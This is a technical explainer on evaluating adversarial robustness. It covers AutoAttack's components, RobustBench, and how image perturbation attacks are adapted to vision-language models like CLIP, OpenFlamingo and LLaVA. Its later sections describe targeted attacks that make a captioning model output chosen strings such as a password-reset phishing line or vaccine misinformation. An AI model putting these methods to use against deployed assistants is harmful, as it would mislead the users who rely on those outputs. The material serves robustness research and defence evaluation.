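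| | Dog | Cat | Car | Ship | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 27 | 24 | 12 | 10 | −3/15 = −0.2 |
| All shifted by 5 | 32 | 29 | 17 | 15 | −3/15 = −0.2 |
| All multiplied by 100 | 2,700 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,000 | −300/1,500 = −0.2 |

This holds for any logits. If every z becomes az + b, with a > 0, the b cancels in each difference. That leaves a factor of a in both the numerator and the denominator, which also cancels. The loss is therefore unchanged for every picture, and so is its gradient with respect to the pixels.

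DLR lies between −1 and 0 when the model classifies an image correctly and is positive when it misclassifies it. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because, with the second-highest, the ratio would be −1 for every correctly classified image and its gradient would be zero.

The targeted version has to avoid the same trap. It replaces the strongest rival with a target class t, and if t happens to be the class in third place, the old denominator would again give −1. Croce and Hein therefore use the average of the third and fourth logits:

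Targeted-DLR(x, y) = −(zᵧ − zₜ) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

With "car" as the target, the loss is −15/16 instead of a constant −1, and with "cat" it is −3/16. Adding b to every logit also raises the average of two logits by b, so shifts and scaling cancel as before. The untargeted formula needs at least three classes, and the targeted one needs at least four.

The ordinary margin loss did almost as well as DLR on average, but it occasionally failed badly. On individual models, it left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and it never beat DLR by more than 5 points.

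AutoAttack runs APGD with the targeted loss nine times per picture, for 100 iterations each. Each run targets a different one of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original picture. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. Targeting classes separately can help because an untargeted run can use up its iterations on one wrong class when another would have been easier to reach. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes) and ImageNet, nine targeted runs beat five untargeted ones on 35 of 36 models, by as much as 12.5 points.

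AutoAttack includes the untargeted cross-entropy version and runs it once for 100 iterations. Croce and Hein kept it because it is widely used and because it was the strongest attack on models with random components.

### FAB: the nearest boundary

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest perturbation, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does, but it has neither a step size nor a constant c to search for. In the targeted version that AutoAttack uses, it works as follows:

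1. Compute the gradient of the difference between the target's logit and the correct class's logit at the current picture. Treat the model as linear there, so that the boundary between the two classes becomes a flat surface.
2. Find the point on this surface nearest to the current picture, and the point on it nearest to the original picture. Both must have valid pixel values.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, slightly overshooting the surface.
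4. If the model now gives a wrong answer, save the picture if it is the closest so far, and go 10% of the way back to the original.
5. Repeat, then search the line between the original and the closest adversarial picture for one that is closer still.

The point nearest to the original picture keeps the search from drifting away from it. An older attack, DeepFool, also steps to a flat approximation of the boundary, but it doesn't use the original picture after the start and stops at the first wrong answer. FAB continues along the boundary to look for a point closer to the original.

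Under the L∞ norm, the estimated distance to the boundary is

|zᵧ − zₜ| / (sum of the absolute values of the entries of ∇ₓ(zᵧ − zₜ))

Suppose the correct class leads by 3 and the entries of the gradient add up to 1.2 for each step of 1/255. The distance is then 3/1.2, or 2.5 steps, well within a budget of 4. Multiplying the logits by 100 turns this into 300/120, which is still 2.5. This is why FAB worked on Pang and colleagues' network. When Croce and Hein ran it on the original logits without tuning, robust accuracy fell to 0.3%.

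The original, untargeted FAB considers the boundary with every other class at each iteration, so it needs a gradient for every class. This is practical with ten classes but not with ImageNet's thousand. AutoAttack's targeted version again uses nine target classes, with 100 iterations each, and accepts any wrong answer, even if it is not the target. FAB itself does not limit the size of its perturbations to ε, so the evaluation counts a picture as broken only if the perturbation FAB finds is within ε.

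### Square Attack: no gradients

Both APGD and FAB fail if the gradient points in a useless direction. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a black-box attack that needs only the model's score for each class. It is a random search that changes part of the picture, keeps the change if it helps, and otherwise undoes it.

The L∞ version starts by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it raises or lowers each of the three colours by ε, chosen at random. It then repeats these steps:

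1. Pick a square at a random position.
2. For each of the three colours, choose +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to every value in the square.
3. Clip the result to the budget and to valid pixels.
4. Run the model. If the lead of the correct class has shrunk, keep the new picture. If not, go back to the old one.

The change is 2ε because that is the full width of the box. Adding 2ε moves a value at −ε to +ε, while a value already at +ε would go to 3ε and is clipped back to +ε. Every value therefore stays at one of its two limits, unless it reaches black or white first. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this design because successful L∞ perturbations usually lie at the corners of the box.

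The squares shrink during the search, much as APGD's steps do. In AutoAttack, the first squares cover 80% of the picture, and their area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 iterations. On a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 picture, their sides shrink from 29 pixels to 4. The search stops when the model makes a mistake or after 5,000 queries.

Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes and squares because convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the picture, are particularly sensitive to them. This reason may not apply to encoders like LLaVA's, which cut the picture into patches.

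Square Attack is usually the weakest of the four on photographs. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's main comparison, accuracy was 66.6% under Square Attack and 59.5% under the targeted version of APGD. Square Attack is useful for models on which the other three attacks fail.

### Why the worst case counts

Suppose that, of ten pictures, one attack breaks pictures 1 to 6 and another breaks pictures 4 to 8. The first leaves a robust accuracy of 40% and the second leaves 50%. Together they break pictures 1 to 8, so the combined robust accuracy is 20%. Averaging the two results would give 45%, which is higher than the 40% from the first attack alone.

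The combined figure is the right one because an image is robust only if no allowed perturbation changes the model's answer, so one success from any attack shows that the image is not robust. It also measures robustness against an attacker who can try several methods and use whichever works.

Something similar happens with real models. On a CIFAR-10 defence by Wang and Zhang, the targeted version of APGD left accuracy at 29.7% and FAB left it at 29.1%, but all four attacks together left it at 26.9%. In other cases the ensemble adds almost nothing. On the model that Square Attack left at 66.6%, the targeted APGD alone left 59.54% and the full ensemble 59.53%, a difference of one picture in a test set of 10,000.

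AutoAttack runs four attacks in order: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR, FAB and Square Attack. Each attack receives only the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break, because one successful attack is enough to count a picture as broken. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a paper about a public leaderboard of the same name, describes this procedure.

The project page of Croce and colleagues has a small demonstration that runs only the first two attacks, the second in its untargeted form, on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures. The model classified 46 pictures correctly before any attack. APGD with cross-entropy made it misclassify 19 of those, and APGD with DLR, run on the remaining 27, made it misclassify one more. That left 26 of the 50 pictures correct, or 52%. An ordinary PGD attack left accuracy at 58% on the same pictures.

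The order saves a lot of computation on weak models, while a thorough evaluation takes the most computation on the most robust ones. Breaking a picture with the first attack takes at most about 100 forward and 100 backward passes. A picture that survives all four attacks takes about 7,800 forward and 1,900 backward passes, and Square Attack uses 5,000 of those forward passes.

### The 2020 evaluation

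Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on models from 35 papers that had proposed defences. The main part of the study covered 49 deterministic models, 43 trained for robustness under L∞ and six under L2. For all but one, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. AutoAttack produced these reductions with the same settings on every model, without being adapted to each defence.

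The exception was close. The original paper reported 52.81%, and AutoAttack left 52.84%. The original authors had used a form of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, far more computation than AutoAttack needs. PGD can therefore give a good estimate if the tester puts in enough work, but many of the other papers had not managed this. (Some had also measured robust accuracy on only part of the test set, which may account for some of the smaller differences.)

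Two of the CIFAR-10 defences show why a single attack is not enough. All figures are percentages, measured at a budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues (2020) | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao and colleagues (2020) | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

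APGD with cross-entropy fooled Pang and colleagues' network on very few pictures, despite its better step rule, because of the scale of the logits. DLR and FAB both avoided this problem. Pang and colleagues knew that cross-entropy made a poor attack on their network, so they used their own loss for the attack instead and reported 31.4% robust accuracy. Their evaluation was more careful than usual, but every picture had an adversarial image, and their attack failed to find some of them.

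Xiao and colleagues' defence makes the network discontinuous, so its output can jump after a very small change to the picture. A gradient gives little information about the output beyond a jump. FAB did not break any pictures, so the model's accuracy under FAB, 79.28%, is the same as its clean accuracy. Square Attack did much better because it only compares scores before and after a change. The gradient-based attacks still broke some pictures that Square Attack had missed, about 2% of the whole test set.

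Testing Xiao and colleagues' model without Square Attack would have greatly overestimated its robustness. But a tester who used only Square Attack would have concluded that Pang and colleagues' model withstood attacks on more than a third of the pictures. APGD with the targeted DLR loss was the most dependable attack. It was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, while each of the others fell more than 50 points behind on at least one model.

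Square Attack was also the strongest attack on most models that classify handwritten digits. On one of them, it reduced accuracy to 88%, while each gradient-based attack left accuracy at about 94% or more.

### Models with random components

Some defences add randomness to the model, so the same picture can get different answers on different runs. A single gradient then reflects the random choices of one run, and a picture that fools the model once may not fool it again. Croce and Hein made several changes to the ensemble for such models.

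APGD computes the gradient 20 times at each picture and follows the average, which is called Expectation over Transformation. Averaging cancels much of the noise and leaves the direction that works across runs. Both APGD attacks use untargeted losses and run once each. Square Attack keeps a change only if it lowers the average loss over 20 forward passes, and it stops after 1,000 iterations because each one takes 20 times as much computation.

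The randomised version of AutoAttack leaves out FAB because the images it produces lie very close to the decision boundary, as do those of the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0, so a small random variation can restore the correct answer. Cross-entropy works well against this randomness because it pushes images further past the boundary.

Scoring also has to allow for chance, so Croce and Hein ran the model five times on each attacked picture. For each original picture, they chose the adversarial version that the model misclassified most often, and they reported the average accuracy on the chosen versions.

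In all nine tests of randomised defences, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy below the figure reported in the defence's paper, by more than 10 points in seven of them. The robust accuracy of one defence, by Yang and colleagues, fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%, although Croce and Hein ran only the two APGD attacks on it because the model was slow.

### A minimal test

Croce and Hein wanted AutoAttack to become the "minimal test for any new defense", and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. Other attacks can therefore lower a model's robust accuracy further. For the model of Xiao and colleagues, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 18.5%, which showed that the reported 52.4% was far too high. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, the figure fell to 7.4%.

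A black-box attack has less information than a white-box attack, so it should not normally do better. If it does, the gradients are probably misleading. Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack check for this automatically. It prints a warning if the black-box Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. The warning means that the reported robust accuracy may be too high and that the model may need to be tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed for its particular defence.

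Later work also improved on AutoAttack against more conventional defences. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) built ensembles with a program that repeatedly adds whichever attack lowers robust accuracy most per extra iteration. They tested these ensembles on 45 leading defences from RobustBench. For all but one defence, they measured robust accuracy at least as low as existing ensembles did, and for 29 it was lower than any result known at the time. AutoAttack's four attacks with fixed settings are therefore a good starting point, but other combinations can be stronger.

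### How RobustBench uses it

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as the standard evaluation for its L∞ and L2 leaderboards. The L∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. When the organisers have the model, they run the evaluation themselves, so those results do not depend on how carefully the developers tested it.

Croce and colleagues accept a model onto their leaderboard only if its gradients with respect to the picture are generally nonzero, it gives the same output every time for the same picture, and it doesn't solve an optimisation problem while processing a picture. These rules exclude the randomised models for which Croce and Hein had built a separate version of AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues explain that averaging gradients does not always defeat randomness, and that the definition of robust accuracy changes if a model's output can vary between runs. They prefer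 a reliable comparison of fewer models to an unreliable comparison of all of them, but acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard.

The leaderboard also accepts results from other attacks. Beside AutoAttack's figure, it lists the "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest anyone has obtained. For the leading CIFAR-10 model in the original paper, AutoAttack's figure was 66.58% and the best known was 66.56%. The gap is small because this model relied on adversarial training, which does not prevent gradient-based attacks from finding the model's weaknesses.

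The project page describes the full version of AutoAttack as the standard evaluation for L∞ robustness, and calls AutoAttack and adaptive attacks complementary. In the page's list of downloadable CIFAR-10 models, Croce and colleagues report a highest robust accuracy of 73.71%, for a model with 93.68% clean accuracy. An ordinary model without adversarial training has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The model that came first in the main CIFAR-10 comparison of 2020, with 59.53% robust accuracy, is 35th in this list. Results from different years can be compared because the test has stayed the same, but an unchanging test also gives developers a fixed target to work towards.

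Researchers also use AutoAttack outside the leaderboard. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a paper on whether models leak their training data, used it to measure adversarial robustness on 1,024 images per model at several L∞ budgets. The paper lists the fixed settings and the variety of attacks among the reasons AutoAttack is popular.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questioned whether the leaderboard tests the right thing. It found that even simple detectors could recognise nearly all of AutoAttack's images at 8/255, and concluded that such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. It also found that AutoAttack became less effective as image resolution increased. The detection result is a good reason not to use the leaderboard to predict how real attacks will fare. It is a weaker objection to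 the measurement itself, because AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detectors, and an attacker who knew about the detector could include it in the loss.

All four attacks are designed for a classifier that scores each class in a fixed list. CLIP's zero-shot classification fits, and some studies run parts of AutoAttack on it. A model that writes captions has no such list, so it lacks the three class logits that DLR compares and the boundary between two classes that FAB approaches.

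## How are these attacks applied to a vision-language model?

An attack on a vision-language model uses the same search procedure as PGD or APGD but changes the loss. The new loss has to define what counts as a wrong answer, which is harder when the output is a sentence than when it is a label. The loss also determines how many parts of the model the attacker needs access to.

### Four objectives

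In zero-shot classification with CLIP, the attack raises the cross-entropy loss on the correct class y:

maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: −log( exp(s · cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(tᵧ))) / Σₖ exp(s · cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(tₖ))) )

The class sentences tₖ don't depend on the image, so the attacker runs the text encoder once per class and then needs gradients only through the image encoder. The attacker must know the class names and the wording around them. Schlarmann and colleagues put each class name into a set of templates and averaged the resulting vectors, so an attacker who knew only "A photo of a dog" would have slightly wrong vectors.

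An attacker who doesn't know the classes can push the picture's embedding as far as possible from where it started:

maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂²

An attack can maximize the distance between the image encoder's embeddings of the original and perturbed images. This requires only the image encoder, without a label, prompt or language model. The attack must start from a random perturbation because the distance is at its minimum of zero at the original image, so the gradient is also zero and the signed step has no direction.

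A large distance does not guarantee a wrong answer, but a small one can rule it out. Schlarmann and colleagues proved an inequality for comparing two encoders, and the same algebra works for a clean embedding u and an attacked embedding v. For any sentence vector w,

|cos(v, w) − cos(u, w)| ≤ 2‖v − u‖₂ / ‖u‖₂

Suppose u has length 10 and no allowed perturbation can move it by more than 0.05. Each cosine then changes by at most 0.01. For the dog picture from earlier, with cosines of 0.27 for "dog" and 0.24 for "cat", "dog" stays ahead by at least 0.01. In practice nobody knows the largest possible movement, because an attack may find only a smaller one.

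Schlarmann and colleagues ran 100 steps of APGD on this kind of objective at 4/255 for 500 ImageNet images, and measured the squared distance from the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. The average was 903.8 for the original encoder, 81.9 for FARE⁴ and 335.0 for TeCoA⁴. But TeCoA⁴'s average was already 292.7 on unattacked images, because its training had moved the embeddings. Distance from another encoder's embedding therefore combines the effects of the attack and the retraining.

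The attacker also has to choose whether to target the vector for the whole picture or the vectors for its patches. FARE's training loss uses only the whole-picture vector, while LLaVA takes patch vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer. An attack on the whole-picture vector may also disturb the patch vectors, but it doesn't optimise for that.

For a model that writes text, the attack can make a correct caption or answer less likely. It raises the loss that the model's developers lowered in training:

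maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x + δ, prompt)

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of a human-written reference answer. The attacker needs the encoder, the projection, the language model, the prompt and the reference. In a single forward pass, the model receives the reference and computes the probability of each token given the ones before it. The model doesn't generate any text during the attack.

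The loss can therefore rise a lot while the caption stays correct. Suppose a reference begins "A dog running", and the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, for a loss of 1.02. If the attack reduces the probability of "A" to 0.01 and leaves the other two unchanged, the loss rises to 4.93, but the model may write "The dog running" instead. Evaluators have to score the answer the model writes after the attack.

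Finally, the attacker can choose a string y* and make it more likely:

minimise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: −Σₜ log p(y*ₜ | y*₁ … y*ₜ₋₁, x + δ, prompt)

The targeted attack requires the same access to the model as the untargeted one, but no correct answer. It also has a useful stopping point, which the untargeted loss lacks. If the sum of the target tokens' negative log-probabilities falls below 0.69, every token has a probability above 50%, so a model that always picks the most likely token will write the target string exactly.

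| Objective | Image encoder | Class names and templates | Language model and prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | needed | needed | – | needed |
| Embedding distance | needed | – | – | – |
| Correct text less likely | needed | – | needed | needed |
| Chosen text more likely | needed | – | needed | – |

The choice of objective changes the image an attack produces. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) attacked 10,000 ImageNet pictures with PGD under several objectives and measured how similar each attacked picture was to the original, to its class sentence and to a detailed caption. Their caption objective used CLIP's training loss, which compares a picture with whole captions, rather than a language model's token probabilities.

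| Objective of the attack | Cosine with the clean picture | With the class sentence | With the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Wrong class | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| Embedding distance | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| Caption mismatch | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

Each attack did the most damage to the quantity it optimised. The attack on the class label left a cosine similarity of 0.203 with the caption, twice that left by the attack on the caption. A model that resists attacks on its labels may still be vulnerable to attacks on its captions.

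The objectives are still related, because an attack on LLaVA's text output has to act through the image encoder. Malik and colleagues compared the visual features of clean and attacked images after LLaVA's projection. The average cosine similarity was only about 0.53 with the standard CLIP encoder and about 0.95 with their most robust model.

### The logit scale in the loss

The formula for the wrong-class objective includes CLIP's scale factor s, which Schlarmann and colleagues omit from theirs. Waseda and colleagues include the scale in the caption loss, by dividing by a "temperature" equal to 1/s, but leave it out of the loss on class labels. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the cosines by s.

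Write cᵢ for the cosine with class i and pᵢ for its probability. With s · cᵢ as the logit, the cross-entropy gradient given earlier becomes

∇ₓL = s · ( −(1 − pᵧ)∇ₓcᵧ + Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ∇ₓcᵢ )

The s in front doesn't affect a signed step, but the s inside the probabilities does, because it determines how much each wrong class contributes. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, and the dog picture has a cosine of 0.27 with "dog", 0.24 with "cat" and 0.15 with each of the other 998.

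| | Probability of "dog" | Probability of "cat" | Share of "cat" in the pull towards wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| s = 100 | 94.7% | 4.7% | 89% |

Without the scale, the attack moves the picture away from "dog" and towards the average of all the other classes, with little extra weight on "cat", the easiest one to reach. With the scale, it moves the picture mainly towards "cat". In a two-class problem there is only one wrong class, so the sign of the gradient is the same with or without the scale.

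A large scale can cause the opposite problem, the vanishing gradient described earlier. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient vanishes when the gap between the logits reaches about 100, which at s = 100 is a lead of 1.0 in cosine. The cosines in Waseda and colleagues' table are far too small for that. In 16-bit arithmetic, a gap of about 17 is enough unless the software computes the probabilities at higher precision. That is a lead of 0.17 in cosine, which a confident model could plausibly reach.

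A formula may leave out the scale s even when the code uses it. With 1,000 classes and no scale, a cosine of 1 with the correct sentence and −1 with all the others gives the correct class a probability of only 0.7%. The training loss could then never fall below 4.9, which would be an odd choice, so the formulas without s are probably shorthand. Anyone comparing two results should check the code. The scale doesn't affect the DLR loss, which is a good reason to run it alongside cross-entropy.

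### How much of AutoAttack carries over

All four attacks in AutoAttack can run on zero-shot CLIP if there are enough classes. PCAM, a dataset of tissue images, has only two classes, which is too few for the DLR loss, so Schlarmann and colleagues used only the cross-entropy loss on that dataset.

In practice, papers on CLIP often run half of the ensemble, and some of them still call it AutoAttack.

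| | Name used | Attacks run |
|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | The first two attacks of AutoAttack | APGD with cross-entropy and with targeted DLR, 100 iterations each |
| Waseda and colleagues | AutoAttack | Cross-entropy and DLR losses |
| Liu and colleagues | AutoAttack | APGD with cross-entropy and with DLR |

Schlarmann and colleagues state in their main text what they ran, while Waseda and colleagues label their tables "AutoAttack" and specify the two losses in an appendix. Both groups shortened the test, which is understandable given the computation it requires, and also limited it to 1,000 images per dataset.

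Adding FAB and Square Attack could only have lowered these figures, so each is an upper bound on what the full AutoAttack would give. How far the figures would fall depends on the defence. Schlarmann's and Waseda's groups tested encoders with ordinary adversarial training, where the two missing attacks may make almost no difference, as with the most robust classifier in Croce and Hein's main comparison.

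The omission matters more for Liu and colleagues. Their defence generates a new prompt for every picture and combines the model's outputs over 32 randomly altered copies, so its gradients are noisy. They reported 31.86% robust accuracy under the two APGD attacks on DTD, a dataset of textures, at 4/255. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, could have shown whether the noise had weakened those attacks. Liu and colleagues also ran a separate PGD attack that averages the gradient over four random draws. This reduces the noise, but the attack still relies on gradients.

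Much less of AutoAttack fits a model that writes text:

- APGD's step rule carries over completely, since it needs only a loss and its gradient.
- Cross-entropy becomes the sum over tokens.
- DLR has no direct equivalent. One could compute it over the vocabulary at each position, but it would then measure whether the next token is "A" or "The", not whether the answer is wrong.
- FAB has no class boundary to approach.
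- Square Attack could use the probability of a reference caption as its score. With 5,000 queries per picture, each through a language model with billions of parameters, this would be expensive.

Margin losses can be adapted too. Malik and colleagues ran both APGD and versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack on LLaVA. But most evaluations of models that write text use only APGD, so the resulting robustness figures are based on less varied attacks than AutoAttack figures are.

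### The first step: Schlarmann and Hein

In 2023, Schlarmann and Hein applied both text objectives to the 9-billion-parameter version of OpenFlamingo, which contains the language model MPT-7B. They assumed full access to the weights and ran 500 iterations of APGD in 32-bit arithmetic, the most their computing resources allowed, on 1,000 pictures from each of four datasets. They changed APGD only by halving its first step to ε, which they found made the attack stronger.

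Each untargeted attack used a single reference caption or answer. In VizWiz, a question-answering dataset, "unanswerable" is often one of the ten human answers to a question. Attacking that answer would do little to a model that had answered the question properly, so Schlarmann and Hein chose a different answer unless more than half of the people had said "unanswerable".

The scores below are for OpenFlamingo without example pictures in the prompt. COCO and Flickr30k are caption datasets scored with CIDEr, and the other two datasets use VQA accuracy in per cent.

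| | COCO | Flickr30k | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.01 | 59.57 | 34.72 | 17.94 |
| ε = 1/255 | 9.59 | 7.45 | 1.92 | 3.05 |
| ε = 4/255 | 1.69 | 1.17 | 1.14 | 2.06 |

A change of one step (1/255) per colour value was enough to destroy most of the model's performance. At 4/255, the COCO score fell below the 3.01 that shuffled human captions receive. The captions could describe a different scene altogether. Before the attack, the model captioned one photograph "A herd of horses grazing in a field". At 1/255 it described a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket, and at 4/255 it wrote "Pitbull getting a flu shot".

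OpenFlamingo can also take example pictures with captions before the final picture. Four examples raised its clean COCO score to 94.56 but gave almost no protection. An attack at 1/255 that could change only the final picture lowered the score to 11.30.

The examples helped the attacker in targeted attacks. The table shows how often the output contained the complete target string.

| Target and budget | No examples | Four examples, final picture attacked | Four examples, all five pictures attacked |
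|---|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password", 1/255 | 51.7% | 53.2% | 86.0% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination", 1/255 | 4.0% | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| The same vaccination string, 4/255 | 83.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

With all five pictures, the attacker can change five times as many colour values, each within the same limit. The longer string was harder to produce, as expected, because every token has to be correct. Schlarmann and Hein thought more iterations would raise these rates, so the 4% shouldn't count as evidence that the model is robust to attacks targeting the string at 1/255.

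### APGD-Ensemble

If the attack uses a single reference, the model may avoid the attacked wording and still be right, as with the "dog running" caption. A year later, Schlarmann and colleagues built a pipeline that attacks several references in turn. Malik and colleagues call it APGD-Ensemble. Every stage runs APGD on a token loss, and only the text and the numerical precision change, so despite its name the pipeline lacks AutoAttack's variety of methods.

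For captions, it works as follows:

1. Take the five human captions that COCO and Flickr30k provide for each picture.
2. Run 100 iterations of APGD against the first caption, in half precision.
3. Let the model write a caption for the attacked picture and compute its CIDEr score.
4. If the score is below 10 on COCO or below 2 on Flickr30k, count the picture as broken and stop. Otherwise attack the next human caption.
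5. For each picture that survives all five attacks, find the human caption whose attack led to the lowest score. Attack it again in single precision, starting from the perturbation already found.

Half precision stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32. This saves time and memory, but it keeps only about three significant digits and rounds very small numbers to zero, which can erase the sign of a gradient entry. The single-precision stage avoids some of these errors, and the pipeline uses the extra time and memory only on the pictures that need it.

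Question answering needs a stricter rule, so the pipeline attacks the five most frequent of the ten human answers and counts a picture as broken only when the model's answer earns no credit. Suppose six people called a bus "red", two called it "dark red", one called it "maroon" and one called it "orange". An attack on "red" might make the model answer "dark red", which still earns two thirds of the credit. The pipeline then attacks "dark red", and so on through the list.

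Pictures that survive this get targeted attacks in single precision, first with "Maybe" as the target and then with "Word". Schlarmann and colleagues don't explain the choice, but an untargeted attack can push the model from one acceptable answer to another, whereas hardly anyone would answer a question about a bus with "Word". On TextVQA, where the questions are about writing in the picture, "Maybe" was enough and they left out "Word".

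Removing broken pictures early makes the pipeline faster. On 200 pictures from each of two datasets, it averaged 40 minutes per setting, compared with 5 hours and 8 minutes for the older single-precision attack, and it produced lower scores than that attack in every setting.

The pipeline stops attacking a picture once its caption score falls below the threshold, so a COCO picture with a score of 9 stays at 9 even if another attack could have reduced it to 0. Small differences between models with scores near zero therefore mean little. Every stage also follows gradients, so a defence that makes its gradients useless could defeat every stage. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for that case, but this pipeline has no equivalent.

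Papers also report results for a simpler attack under a similar name. In Malik and colleagues' tables, "APGD" means 100 half-precision iterations against one reference, equivalent to a single pass through steps 2 and 3. The full pipeline has a separate column. Both attacks have an untargeted goal, even though the pipeline uses "Maybe" and "Word" as targets to reach it. To test whether an attacker can force a particular sentence, Schlarmann and colleagues ran a separate targeted attack with 10,000 iterations, using six target strings and 25 images for each.

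### From the image file to the encoder

Before an image reaches the encoder, the model's software resizes it, sometimes cuts it into tiles, and normalises its colour values. Each step can change what a budget of 4/255 means.

Normalisation subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation, which for CLIP is about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The budget ε has to apply to the colour values before this step. If an evaluator applies ε = 4/255 to the normalised values by mistake, the picture itself changes by only 0.27 × 4/255, or about 1.1/255, yet the model seems to withstand 4/255. The usual solution is to treat normalisation as the first layer of the model, so that the attack works on ordinary colour values and the gradient passes through the division.

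An attacker can change a picture before or after it is resized for the model. Suppose the software halves a picture's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. If an attack changes the values in a block by +4, −4, +4 and −4, the average change is 0 and the perturbation disappears. If the attack computes gradients through the resizing step, it changes all four values in the same direction, and the full change of 4 survives. Attacking the resized picture directly avoids this cancellation, but the result works as intended only if the attacker can deliver a picture of exactly that size.

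Evaluations differ in whether they resize every picture before attacking it. Waseda and colleagues resized them all to 224 × 224. Schlarmann and colleagues did the same for most datasets but kept CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 at their original resolution. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values at its original size and 150,528 at 224 × 224, so enlarging it gives the attacker 49 times as many values to adjust.

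That should make the enlarged pictures easier to attack, but the published figures don't clearly show it. For CIFAR-10 at 4/255, Schlarmann and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 37.1% for TeCoA⁴ and 34.6% for FARE⁴ at the original picture size. Waseda and colleagues tested published TeCoA and FARE encoders of the same size, apparently the same versions, on enlarged pictures and got 36.7% for TeCoA and 38.0% for FARE. Each figure comes from 1,000 pictures, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance. The two groups may also have used different class sentences, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of resolution.

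The encoder's resolution also matters. Malik and colleagues used a version of LLaVA that takes 336 × 336 images, but the original FARE encoder was trained at 224 × 224. They therefore retrained FARE⁴ at the larger size, and they warn that their results may differ from the original ones for this reason.

Some newer models cut a large picture into tiles, encode each tile separately, and add a smaller copy of the whole picture. Each pixel value then affects the language model through both its tile and the smaller copy, so the gradient has to include both paths. An attack that uses only the gradient through the tiles may leave the smaller copy nearly intact, and the model can still answer from that copy.

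The last step is to save the picture, which rounds every colour value to a whole number from 0 to 255. Rounding can't push a picture over a budget of 4/255, because the original values and the limits are also whole numbers on this scale. Signed steps push many values to a limit, and rounding leaves those values unchanged. JPEG compression makes larger changes and can take values outside the budget, so a lossless format such as PNG is safer for a test. A careful evaluator saves the attacked picture, reloads it, and checks that no value differs from the original by more than 4 before recording the model's answer.

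## What makes one attack stronger than another?

A robustness score can fall for two reasons. A larger budget ε lets the attacker change the picture more, so fewer pictures are robust. A better search finds adversarial images that lay within the budget all along. For a classifier,

measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy at ε + share of pictures whose adversarial images the attack missed

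Suppose 35 of 100 pictures survive an attack at 4/255, but only 20 would survive every possible change within that limit. A better search at 4/255 can bring the count down towards 20 but not below it. An attack at 8/255 may go below 20, because fewer pictures withstand the larger changes. The number of iterations, the step size, the loss, the restarts, the reference answers and the numerical precision are all parts of the search, so they affect only the gap between the number of pictures that survive the attack and the number that are robust at that limit.

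If two teams test the same model on the same pictures at the same ε and get different robust accuracies, the lower one is closer to the true value. If they used different values of ε, both may be right. The same applies to caption scores, where the true value is the lowest average score that any allowed perturbations could produce.

### The budget

Every image that a budget ε of 2/255 allows is also allowed at 4/255, so the true robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall as ε grows. How fast it falls depends on the model. Schlarmann and colleagues trained small CLIP encoders at a budget of 1/255 and measured their ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, at that budget and at larger ones.

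| Encoder | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 62.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 1/255 | 70.3 | 53.2 | 34.5 | 8.0 |
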